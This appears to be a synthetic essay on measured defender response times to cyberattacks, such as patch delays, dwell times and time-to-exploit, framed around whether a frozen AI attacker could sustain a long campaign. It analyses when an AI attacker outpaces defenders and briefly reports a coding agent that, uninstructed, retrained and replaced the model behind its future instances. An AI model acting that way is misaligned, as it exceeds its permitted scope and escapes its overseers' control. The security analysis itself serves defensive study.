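# How Fast Institutions Respond to New Attacks: The Measured Record and What It Means for an AI Attacker

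## Why the speed of the defenders' response matters

Incident response means dealing with an attack that has already begun. When the attack is of a new kind, defenders have to notice it, work out how it operates, build a countermeasure, and put the countermeasure in place wherever the same attack might happen next. In computer security, people have been timing some of these steps for more than two decades. Security companies count the days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone finds out, software makers publish the dates of their fixes, and government agencies keep lists of the flaws that attackers have used. Because these measurements describe computers and networks, applying them to attacks on a water supply or an election requires a further argument.

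Defenders have long had a practical interest in response times. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Speed of Security*, pointed out that worms cross the world in minutes and that new attack tools become popular within weeks, and concluded that trained people have to watch a network around the clock. Response times also bear on whether an AI system that doesn't learn while it works could complete a long attack against defenders who do.

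### An attacker that cannot learn on the job

An advanced AI model is first trained and then used, as Daniel Wilf-Townsend explained in Lawfare in 2025. In training, the model encodes what it learns in a large set of numbers called weights, which typically stay the same when people later use the model on new inputs. A model is frozen if its weights do not change during use. It can still draw on its context, meaning the text in front of it, and on notes it has saved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the everyday example of a coding assistant that makes the same mistake after its user has corrected it a hundred times. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares such a system to a skilled person with a rare amnesia that prevents new memories from forming. That person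 could do simple office work from written instructions, but almost every job has subtleties that people learn by doing it.

Now make the frozen model an attacker. The case for expecting it to fail in a long campaign runs like this:

1. The model's methods are the ones it had when training ended.
2. Each use of a method gives defenders something to study.
3. Defenders change their systems according to what they find, and the method stops working.
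4. A long campaign needs methods that go on working.

So a frozen model cannot keep up a long campaign, and an AI attacker would have to learn on the job.

The idea that defenders can exploit an attacker's repetition is an old one in network security. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, builds a method of defence on it. The paper divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and finally whatever the intruder came to do. The intruder has to get through all seven, so blocking any one of them stops the attempt. Intruders also have to reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, and each reuse gives defenders another chance to stop them.

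The paper's example is a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, in the process, discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruders returned with the same exploit but new packaging and delivery servers, and evaded the detection that had worked in December. Other defences still stopped them. By June the defenders had detection and blocks in place from weaponization through to command and control. An attacker able only to repeat December's attempt would have run into December's defences in March, which illustrates the frozen-model argument. However, the paper makes the defenders' advantage conditional on their being able to "implement countermeasures faster than adversaries evolve". Because a frozen model's weights do not evolve, the defenders may seem certain to win eventually, but this doesn't establish how long that would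 take.

Fixed defences also become less effective when attackers adapt. *Metis AI* (2026) collects work on classifiers, such as spam filters, whose performance falls quickly after release because the people they are meant to catch change their behaviour, which spammers do within weeks. In a simulation in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), attackers that had learned by trial and error against a set of defenders lowered the defenders' scores significantly more than attackers with a fixed policy did. But that learning happened in training runs before the test, so the result shows the advantage of practising against a defence beforehand, which a frozen model may also have done.

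People disagree about how fixed a frozen model's methods are. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that notes and longer contexts store information without building new knowledge, and that no system of scratchpads would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert. A reader objected that an agent could fill a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet, and asked why that should not count as learning. Byrnes's thought experiment suggests that the answer depends on duration. If a datacentre full of human-like geniuses were sealed for a hundred years, they would produce whole new sciences. Byrnes thinks frozen language models could not do this, but allows that future models might match the geniuses over one minute. Byrnes was not writing about attackers, but the same reasoning applies to them. Being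 frozen hinders an attacker little in a short operation and more in a long one, in proportion to how far the defences have changed.

The premise that an AI attacker stays frozen is also becoming less true in practice. Memory features are already in wide use, and changing a model's weights after release is a subject of research, according to Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says frozen weights give safety measures a "last-mover advantage", since developers can test and adjust a model that then doesn't change. Defenders have a similar advantage against a frozen attacker. Persistent memory weakens it, because conclusions reached in one session can carry over into the next. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports controlled experiments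 in which a coding agent, without being instructed to, retrained and replaced the model behind its own future instances.

### The premise about time

Even if the attacker is frozen in the strictest sense, the argument still depends on the defenders adapting before the attacker finishes, a premise missing from the numbered list. If they adapt only after losing to this attack, they will just be better prepared for the next one.

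The security consultant Winn Schwartau put a version of this into a formula in the late 1990s. According to the formula, which Schwartau discusses in an article for Times Higher Education, a network is secure if its protection lasts longer than the time needed to detect an attack plus the time needed to react, or P > D + R. Schwartau has also explained it using a jewellery shop. If the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, a window that withstands hammering for longer than that protects the shop. If the window offers no protection, the robbers have about two minutes before the police arrive.

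*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns the formula into a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. It opens with an example where quick detection did not help. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the plane, told ground control, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. No Swiss fighter escorted the plane because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

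Against a new method of attack, Schwartau's "reaction" breaks up into three jobs, which different people in different organisations often do. The whole response chain is then:

response time = detection + understanding + building + deployment

Defenders who adapt can defeat the attacker only if this total is shorter than the stage of the campaign they are trying to stop. That stage runs from the first use of a method to the last moment the attacker still needs it. Even a fast enough response can fail, because the countermeasure may not work or the attacker may have another method in reserve.

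To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose defenders take 10 days to detect an attack, 3 to understand it, 7 to build a defence and 30 to deploy it, for a total of 50. An attacker who needs two weeks to break in and copy what it wants finishes 36 days before the defences change. An attacker who needs the same way in for six months faces changed defences less than a third of the way through. Cutting the building step from seven days to one reduces the total to 44 days, which doesn't change the outcome for either attacker.

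The total length of the campaign matters little here. A model that uses one method on a thousand targets in a single night gives defenders only that night to respond, even if it then spends a year exploiting what it took. If it attacks the same targets one after another, later victims can learn from the earlier attacks. Defenders may also have done half the work before anyone attacks, if a friendly researcher found the weakness first. The steps of a response can overlap, too. For example, a company can block a suspicious address before anyone understands what the traffic was for. Organisations also install a countermeasure at different times, so it can arrive in time for one victim and too late for another.

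In one experiment, AI defenders responded quickly enough to hinder an AI attacker, though the circumstances were favourable. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker built on a large language model in practice networks. With nobody defending, the attacker succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of what it attempted, depending on the network. With AI defenders working at the same time, the range fell to between 0 and 55 percent. On two of the networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the most effective defence cut the attacker's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Sessions on that platform lasted an hour, and the defenders needed 3 to 15 minutes for their first round of hardening, so they could respond well before the attack ended.

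Few real organisations could copy that, because the defenders sat on the networks they were protecting and could change them immediately. Some of their changes were also general tightening that would have helped against any attack, so the drop overstates the effect of adapting to this particular attacker. In the same experiment, on a simulated company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did, but then failed to replace the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it took with no defender.

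### The life of a vulnerability

Most of the timing data concern individual software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch, or fix, is a change the software's maker issues to remove the vulnerability. Every vulnerability can pass through the same events, and attackers can begin exploiting it at almost any point among them.

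| Event | What happens | Exploitation that begins after this event |
|---|---|---|
| Created | A mistake enters the software | Zero-day, if an attacker is the first to find the flaw |
| Found | Someone discovers the flaw | Zero-day |
| Reported | The finder tells the maker, usually in private | Zero-day |
| Disclosed | The flaw becomes publicly known | Zero-day if there is no patch yet, otherwise n-day |
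| Patched | The maker releases a fix | N-day |
| Installed | An organisation puts the fix on its own machines | Fails on those machines, still works on others |

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists. An n-day is one they first exploit after the patch is released. Some definitions ignore exploitation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, for example, counts every vulnerability as a zero-day until its patch appears. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of timing because it records whether the exploit or the patch came first.

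The table shows the usual order, which can vary. Disclosure and the patch often come on the same day. Sometimes the finder and the maker agree on an embargo, keeping the details secret until the fix is ready. If the matter is urgent or the maker won't cooperate, the public may learn of the flaw before a fix is ready.

Each publicly disclosed vulnerability gets a catalogue number, its CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which may be reserved well before the details are public. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces CVE-2017-12628, a flaw in the mail server Apache James. The number was reserved in early August 2017 without any public details. On 19 October, the fixed version appeared in a public software repository and Apache announced the security release. During the roughly ten weeks in between, an attacker who had found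 the flaw independently would have had a zero-day. From 19 October the flaw was public, and anyone who had not installed the new version was exposed to an n-day.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a second catalogue, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that the catalogue started on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries, and the paper's data of November 2026 include 1,766 entries from it. The paper treats the publication of an exploit and the observation of an attack as separate events, because working code on a public website proves that an attack is possible but not that anyone has carried one out. The day a flaw enters the catalogue is a third date, which can be years after the first attack.

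The response chain follows this same timeline, which *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) divides into three stages: the period from the start of discovery to the first public announcement, the development of the patch, and the patching of systems already in use. Detection and understanding belong mostly to the first stage, building to the second, and deployment to the third. The software's maker controls the second stage, but the third depends on everyone who runs the software.

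### What "response" can refer to

"Response" can mean repairing one flaw, removing one intruder, or changing the rules that everyone has to follow. These take different amounts of time, so an attacker who is faster than one kind of response may be much slower than another.

*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) found that the median time to repair a flaw was 34 days in the software projects it studied. A repair stops every attacker from using one exploit, but only on the machines that install it, and a model with fifty working exploits can still use the other forty-nine.

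Removing an intruder has in the past taken months, and for most of that time the victim didn't know about the break-in. Farhang and Grossklags found an average of 198 days between break-in and discovery in 150 incidents up to 2016. Removal ends only one attacker's presence in one organisation. If the victim wipes the infected machines but doesn't fix the flaw, the same method will work again the following week, against that victim or another.

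Introducing a law, a binding standard or an export control usually takes months and often years. But such rules can govern things that a patch can't, such as who may rent large amounts of computing power, and they can bind organisations that would not act on a warning.

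## How response times are measured

A response time is the gap between two dates, so figures such as the 34 days to repair a flaw and the 198 days to discover a break-in depend on which dates the analyst chooses. The analyst also has to decide how to summarize cases that differ widely and how to handle those that haven't ended yet.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* measures repair times from two starting points. Qualys sells scanners that look for known flaws on customers' machines, and each of its billion-plus records follows one flaw on one machine. In 2025 the median repair took 13 days from the date CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue, and the mean was 36.5 days. This measure shows how quickly organisations act on a public warning. The median was 9 days and the mean 23.6 when counted from the date a scanner first found the flaw on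 that machine, which shows how quickly organisations act once they can see the problem on their own machines.

Both clocks can start long after attackers have an exploit. Attackers had one for a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, 110 days before the flaw was disclosed, and organisations took another 137 days on average to fix it. A clock started at disclosure leaves out almost half of those 247 days.

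Even the date of disclosure can be hard to establish. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, gives each flaw a publication date, but *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) points out that this is only the day the entry was added to the database. For roughly 30 percent of flaws, that was more than six days after the paper's estimate of the real disclosure date. Individual errors can be much larger. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a 2026 flaw that had the date of a 2024 security notice because the notice's publisher had later added the flaw to it. This made the time from disclosure to patch appear to be 744 days instead of 21.

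Some researchers measure from a much earlier point. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) counts from the code change that introduced the flaw. This is useful for estimating how long an attacker could have found and used the flaw, but it includes years in which the maintainers had nothing to respond to. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) shows how much the starting point can matter in Maven, a system for sharing Java code in which packages depend on other packages. The mean time to a fix, counted from the original flaw, rose from 215 days for the flawed package itself to 2,075 days for packages ten steps removed. It stayed about the same at every step when counted from each package's own faulty version. Maintainers far down the chain were no slower than the others, but they had to wait for the packages before theirs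 to be fixed.

Anyone measuring response time also has to decide when the interval ends. Suppose a company has 100 affected machines and patches the first on day 2, the fiftieth on day 12 and the last on day 80. An attacker who needs only one way in can use the flaw until day 80, while a worm that has to infect most of the network loses its chance around day 12. Qualys counted every machine separately to get its 9-day median. Verizon's 43-day median, which CyberScoop quoted from Verizon's 2026 data breach report, is the time until a flaw is "fully patched".

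### Means, medians and half-lives

Response times usually include many short cases and a few very long ones, which pull the mean far above the median. In a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, the median time until someone published an exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91. People also confuse the two, as when *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, gives Verizon's 43-day median as a mean. The median is also limited because it would stay the same if the slowest half of organisations took ten times as long, and an attacker looking for any unpatched victim will find one in that half.

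A half-life is the time it takes to fix half of the affected systems, with those still unfixed counted in the total. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* puts it at about five months for an average organisation's vulnerabilities. The term comes from radioactive decay, where every halving takes equally long, but patching slows down. In Qualys' data for 2025, 68 percent of cases were open 7 days after the KEV listing and 35 percent after 28 days, so the number almost halved in three weeks. The next halving took at least another nine weeks. If the early pace had continued, almost no cases would have been open after a year, but 9 percent were.

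### Cases that are still open

Suppose a researcher spends 90 days watching ten organisations that have the same flaw. Four patch it, on days 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the other six are still exposed on day 90. The median time to patch for all ten is therefore more than 90 days, but these data can't show how much more. A careless report would leave out the six unpatched organisations and give the median for the other four, which is 15 days.

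Statisticians call the six unfinished cases censored because the researcher knows only that each took longer than 90 days. Leaving them out makes the response look too fast. Counting them as patched on day 90 reduces the error, but the resulting mean of 61.5 days is still too low.

The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each day on which somebody patches, it takes the share of the remaining organisations that did not patch, and multiplies these shares together:

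S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all patching days tᵢ up to day t

Here S(t) is the estimated share still exposed after day t, dᵢ is the number that patch on day tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unpatched and under observation just before that day.

| Day | Unpatched and under observation | Patch that day | Share that does not patch | Estimated share still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
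| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 40 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |

*Original Sin of npm* (2026) explains that the median is the day on which the estimate first drops to 50 percent. The estimate here never drops that low, so there is no median to report.

If every organisation had been observed to the end, simple counting would have given the same 60 percent. The method is useful when some drop out earlier. Suppose two of the six cancel their scanning contract on day 15. They count as unpatched until then and are left out of the calculation afterwards. On day 20, one of the six organisations still unpatched and under observation patches, which lowers the estimate from 80 to 67 percent. On day 40, one of the remaining five patches, which lowers it to 53 percent. This assumes that the two that left would have patched at the same rate as the others. If they left because they had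 stopped caring about security, 53 percent is too low.

The security research firm Cyentia Institute worked through the same problem with 1,000 records modelled on real scanning data, 250 of them still open. The closed records alone had a mean of 70 days and a median of 20. Counting the open ones as closed when last seen raised the mean to 108 days and the median to 24. By the Kaplan-Meier estimate, about 36 percent of flaws were still open after three months. This method couldn't give a mean because the longest-running case was still open, so its final length was unknown. Results from the first two methods also depend on how long someone has been collecting data, because six months of records can't contain a repair that took a year.

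Published figures often leave out open cases. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability* excludes flaws that nobody ever fixed, on the grounds that they "can skew the overall results". The 34-day median that Przymus and colleagues found in software projects covers only fixes made within 365 days of a flaw's publication, so it understates the true median by an unknown amount.

Leaving out open cases can make worse performance look like progress. Qualys reports that the mean time from detection to repair fell from 32.0 days in 2024 to 23.6 in 2025, and concludes that organisations had never been faster at the repairs they completed. Over the same period, the share of cases closed by the end of observation fell from 96.4 to 91.1 percent. A slow repair doesn't raise the mean until someone finishes it, so part of the apparent improvement may come from excluding slow cases that are still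 open. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Verizon's report uses a survival curve, which includes open cases, instead of the usual year-end count.

### Which cases get into the data

Exploitation times exist only for flaws that attackers are known to have used. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws, in a database with more than 418,000 CVE records. Leaving out the other 99 percent makes attackers look much faster than they are against a typical flaw. Choosing well-documented cases may exaggerate their speed further. Qualys had a complete exploitation history for 52 flaws, and attackers used half of them before disclosure, but the company says this group may lean towards high-profile flaws.

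Late recording has the opposite effect, making exploitation look later than it was. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected, 2,401 are the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 come from first-hand observation, nearly all of it by honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. When evidence of exploitation appeared after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days, even excluding the days when catalogues added old flaws in bulk. The security firm Mandiant reports that exploitation in 2025 came an average of seven days before the patch. The two figures cover different flaws, and one counts from disclosure while the other counts from the patch, but late listings probably account for much of the gap.

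Mislabelled events can also distort the results. In a first run of the same study, 40 percent of the "exploitation" dates were actually dates when someone had published exploit code. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

Dwell times, such as those Mandiant publishes, cover only intrusions that someone discovered and then handed to the firm reporting them. They leave out intruders nobody has found, including some of those who stay longest, which biases the figures downward. But companies may handle quickly discovered break-ins themselves and call in outside help only for serious ones, which would bias the figures upward. The first bias certainly exists, but its size is unknown, so the net effect is unclear.

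Scans from outside an organisation cover only systems that face the internet. Administrators tend to patch these first, so the scans probably make patching look faster than it is across the whole network. An unpatched machine that is moved behind a firewall can also look like a patched one. Scanners inside the network avoid this problem, but the organisations that pay for them are probably more careful than average.

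### The median of 1,668 days

*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter, 2026) reports a median time from disclosure to patch of 1,668 days, or about four and a half years, for critical flaws, which score at least 9 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The median for all flaws is 1,335 days. These figures seem to contradict all the other results. The analysis covers 245,456 CVE records from 2009 to 2024, of which about 31,000 were critical.

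Vulnerability records may link to a patch but don't normally give its date, so Sinterhauf and colleagues instead used the date the flaw's NVD entry was last modified, a field defined in NIST's technical guide to the database, *Vulnerabilities*. Many modifications have nothing to do with a patch. In April 2026, for example, NIST corrected about 4,500 severity scores and updated the modification date of each affected entry, according to its *National Vulnerability Database* page.

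Bulk edits like this one are common. In November 2024, six months before the researchers downloaded their data, NIST warned users in *NVD News* to expect "a large shift in the volume" of modifications because the database was about to take in information from more sources. In June 2026, another update reset the date on about 95 percent of all entries. Anyone who repeated the study the next day would have wrongly concluded that nearly every flaw in the database was patched that week.

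The 1,668 days therefore mostly reflect the age of the records and how recently someone edited them. A record published in early November 2020 and edited on the day of the download, 28 May 2025, would show this delay even if the patch had come out within hours. The delays in the paper's own case studies are much shorter. The patch for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, came out within two days, and those for Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a common logging tool, within days. The paper also reports shorter delays for recent years and notes that flaws from 2022 onwards have had less time to show long ones. The substitute date is another, simpler reason for this pattern, because nobody can have edited a new record years after its publication.

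Studies that use the dates of actual fixes find delays of weeks. Among the exploited flaws for which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date a patch after disclosure, the median delay was 13.3 days. That figure comes mostly from Red Hat and Microsoft, two large companies with regular processes for issuing fixes, and is probably too low for software in general. Even allowing for this and for the one-year limit behind the 34-day median, a typical delay of four and a half years is implausible, and that figure should not count as evidence about patching. The paper's other main result is better supported because it uses the actual dates of the events it measures. The average time from reserving a CVE number to publishing the details fell from over 400 days in 2013 to about 33 in 2024.

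### Who produces the figures

Many organisations that publish response times also sell security products. Qualys ends its analysis by recommending automated repair through its own approach, which it calls a Risk Operations Center. Kenna Security commissioned Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction V2* and supplied its data, though Cyentia analysed the data independently.

This is a reason to be careful when choosing headline numbers and drawing conclusions. For instance, in each of the four years Qualys studied, about 60 percent of cases were still open a week after detection. The company compares this to a physical limit on human work, a "speed of light". The figures fit that idea, but they would look the same if organisations had decided that most flaws could wait longer than a week.

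The commercial interest gives much less reason to doubt the underlying counts. Qualys publishes its definitions and some limitations, and its report includes both the reassuring 9-day median and the 35 percent still open after four weeks. But outsiders can't check the underlying records. Public data can be checked but cover far less. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, could trace every date to its source but found a dated patch for only 590 of their 3,758 exploited flaws.

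## How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Mandiant, now part of Google, tracks time to exploit, the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw. The number is negative if exploitation came first. Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* gives an average of 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports −1 for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, or seven days before the patch.

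On these numbers, attackers have gained 70 days in seven years. Some of that gain probably comes from changes in what Mandiant counted.

### Which flaws the average covers

For the earliest period, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 flaws that attackers exploited, or that received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019. A very old flaw could therefore be included if attackers first exploited it in those months. This happened with at least two flaws, CVE-2010-1871 and CVE-2012-0874, which attackers were first seen using in 2019, many years after the patches came out. One flaw first exploited nine years after its patch adds 55 days to the average for 60 flaws.

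Later editions counted only flaws disclosed in the years they covered (246 for 2021–22 and 138 for 2023), so neither could include a nine-year delay. The average could therefore have fallen a long way even if attackers had kept the same pace.

Shares are a better guide here than averages.

| First known exploitation | 2018–19 (60 flaws) | 2023 (138 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 58% | 70% |
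| Within a month after the patch | 27% | 17% |
| More than a month after the patch | 15% | 13% |

Between these two periods the average fell by 58 days, but the share of flaws first exploited more than a month after the patch hardly changed. The clearer change is the rise in zero-days, which made up 62 percent of the flaws in the 2021–22 edition, according to Information Security Buzz. Part of this rise may be due to companies getting better at noticing zero-days, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, so earlier years may have had more of them than were recorded.

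The more recent estimates also left less time for late exploitation to appear. Mandiant published the 2021–22 edition in September 2023, according to Onapsis' *More Aggressive Time-to-Exploit Vulnerability Trends Affect Oracle and SAP Security Too*, which left almost 33 months for someone to first exploit a flaw from January 2021. The next edition appeared in October 2024, which left only 21 months for a flaw from January 2023, and the 2025 estimate left far less time for the flaws it covered. This is another case of censoring, and it makes the latest averages too low.

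Zero-days can also be discovered late, which pushes the average the other way. In its review of 2022 zero-days, Mandiant expected its findings to change as investigators uncovered past incidents. In *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement of the report that contains the −7 figure, Kutscher (2026) calls the figure an estimate and gives neither the number of flaws behind it nor the rule for including them.

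Late recording affects Mandiant's dates as well. Metrick and colleagues used the first report that tied exploitation to a specific date, and noted that such dates are often not made public. For some of the 2023 flaws, the reports gave only a month or a quarter, so Mandiant assumed the latest plausible day. An attack reported for "Q2 2023" would count as 30 June, even if it happened on 1 April. Ten such cases among the 138 could raise the average by as much as 6.5 days, more than the published average of 5. With errors of that size, the difference between −1 and −7 doesn't mean much.

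The count of zero-days also depends on which products are included. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) explains that Mandiant leaves out products that have reached the end of their life. Makers have usually stopped issuing patches for these products, so there may be no patch date to count from. Many organisations still run them and usually won't get a fix.

A different counting rule can produce a very different series. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* describes an analysis that measures the time to exploitation from public disclosure instead of from the patch. The average fell from 745 days to 44 in about five years, and more than 80 percent of the exploited flaws tracked over four years were n-days, compared with 30 percent in Mandiant's 2023 sample. Both series fall steeply, which is some evidence that attackers have become faster. But their latest figures are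 about seven weeks apart, and anyone planning a patching schedule would draw opposite lessons from them.

### Why a negative average can leave time to patch

Suppose attackers exploit 70 flaws 20 days before the patch and another 30 flaws 23 days after it. The average time to exploit is

(70 × −20 + 30 × 23) / 100 = −7.1 days

which is almost exactly Mandiant's estimate for 2025. No patch could have protected the first victims of the 70 zero-days. For the other 30 flaws, anyone who installed the patch within three weeks was ahead of every attacker.

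An average like this can fall even if attackers get no faster. If the delay stays at −20 days for zero-days and 23 days for n-days, a group of 62 zero-days and 38 n-days averages −3.7 days. Changing the mix to 70 and 30, as happened between Mandiant's 2021–22 and 2023 samples, lowers the average to −7.1 days.

The real 2023 sample had 41 n-days. CPO Magazine gives the percentages that attackers had exploited after a day, a week and a month, and says that only two flaws lasted more than six months. Converted into numbers of flaws, the record looks like this:

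| Time since the patch | N-days exploited by then | N-days not yet exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 (12%) | 36 |
| 1 week | 12 (29%) | 29 |
| 1 month | 23 (56%) | 18 |
| 6 months | 39 (95%) | 2 |

An organisation that installed every patch within a week would have fixed 29 of the 138 flaws, or about a fifth, before their first known exploitation. One that took a month would have fixed 18 in time. Cutting the delay from a month to a week would therefore have let it fix 11 more flaws in time, and cutting it from a week to a day another 7.

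This comparison understates how long most defenders have, because time to exploit ends with the first known attack on anyone, and few organisations are the first target. Metrick and colleagues describe a flaw in Adobe Flash, CVE-2018-4878, that the North Korean group APT37 was exploiting as early as September 2017. The Russian group APT28 was using it within 8 days of its disclosure, and criminals within about a month. The flaw's time to exploit is a large negative number, yet a company that interested criminals but not North Korean spies may have had weeks to install the patch. A flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server followed a similar pattern in 2025. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited it before the patches came out in late July, and three more did afterwards.

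Defending against the second wave is not enough if the first attacker targets everyone at once. In September 2025, customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite received extortion emails from people claiming to have stolen their documents. Mandiant traced successful exploitation of a zero-day in that product back to August. For those customers, the attacker had what it wanted before there was a patch to install.

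### How few flaws attackers use

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counts from the publication of the CVE record. Of the flaws it recorded as exploited in 2025, attackers had used about 29 percent on or before that day. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) quotes a higher figure from the security company CrowdStrike, 42 percent before public disclosure. Mandiant's figure for 2023 is 70 percent, but it counts from the patch, which can come out after disclosure. Mandiant also investigates targeted break-ins, so its data probably overrepresents zero-days.

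All three percentages leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. The 3,758 exploited flaws that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found are about 0.9 percent of the CVE records in their database. If VulnCheck's 29 percent applied to them, attackers would have used two or three of every thousand disclosed flaws on or before publication. The true number must be somewhat higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but it would have to be many times higher for most flaws to have been exploited.

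Publicity and public exploits often don't lead to known attacks. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that received media coverage, 58 percent had no known exploitation, according to Help Net Security. Among those with at least one public exploit, the figure was 72 percent. Mandiant's analysts thought that the difficulty of an attack and the value of the target mattered more. They compared a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin with one in Fortinet's firewall software. Attackers exploited the plugin flaw soon after an exploit came out, but took much longer to exploit the Fortinet flaw, even though it received immediate attention and had several public exploits. The plugin flaw was simple enough for automated attacks. The Fortinet flaw involved corrupting a program's memory, and the targets had protections against that, including address space layout randomization (ASLR), which puts a program's data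 in unpredictable places.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

A similar difficulty hindered attackers in October 2026, when two flaws in PHP set off what *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes as mass patching worldwide. PHP is the programming language used by about 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let someone without an account run commands on the server, and they affected every PHP version released in the previous decade.

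Most of the times in the table below come from Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026), GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Amazon, GreyNoise and OffSeq run honeypots, while Cloudflare sees attempts in the traffic it carries for many websites.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz find the flaws, with help from an OpenAI project |
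| 12 October, 21:03 | The PHP project reserves the CVE numbers |
| 17 October | An Amazon honeypot receives the first known attempt |
| 20 October | A forum user leaks some information about the flaws |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq receives a request that may be an attempt |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Further attempts reach Amazon, apparently from several attackers |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise sees its first related activity |
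| 21 October, about 14:00 | The patches and the CVE records come out |
| 45 minutes later | Cloudflare has counted tens of thousands of attempts |
| Two hours after release | The count is in the hundreds of thousands |
| 22 October | The count is in the millions |
| 26 October | News of the first successful attacks on honeypots; CISA lists both flaws as exploited |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker takes over a GreyNoise honeypot for the first time |

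Somebody outside the group preparing the patches knew enough to try to exploit the flaw on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon's researchers couldn't tell how the attacker knew about it, or whether the attempts they saw before the patch would have worked against a real server.

The leak also alerted defenders. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna were among those that took websites offline until they could patch them. Some of Japan's banks also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Disconnecting a server is disruptive, but it takes minutes and doesn't depend on the software's maker.

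For several days, none of the millions of attempts led to a confirmed break-in. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that no attack had worked so far, and Germany's security agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. By the next day, the operators of a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined in and VulnCheck had found a way around ASLR, but Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that there was still no confirmed compromise. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October but withdrew the claim two days later.

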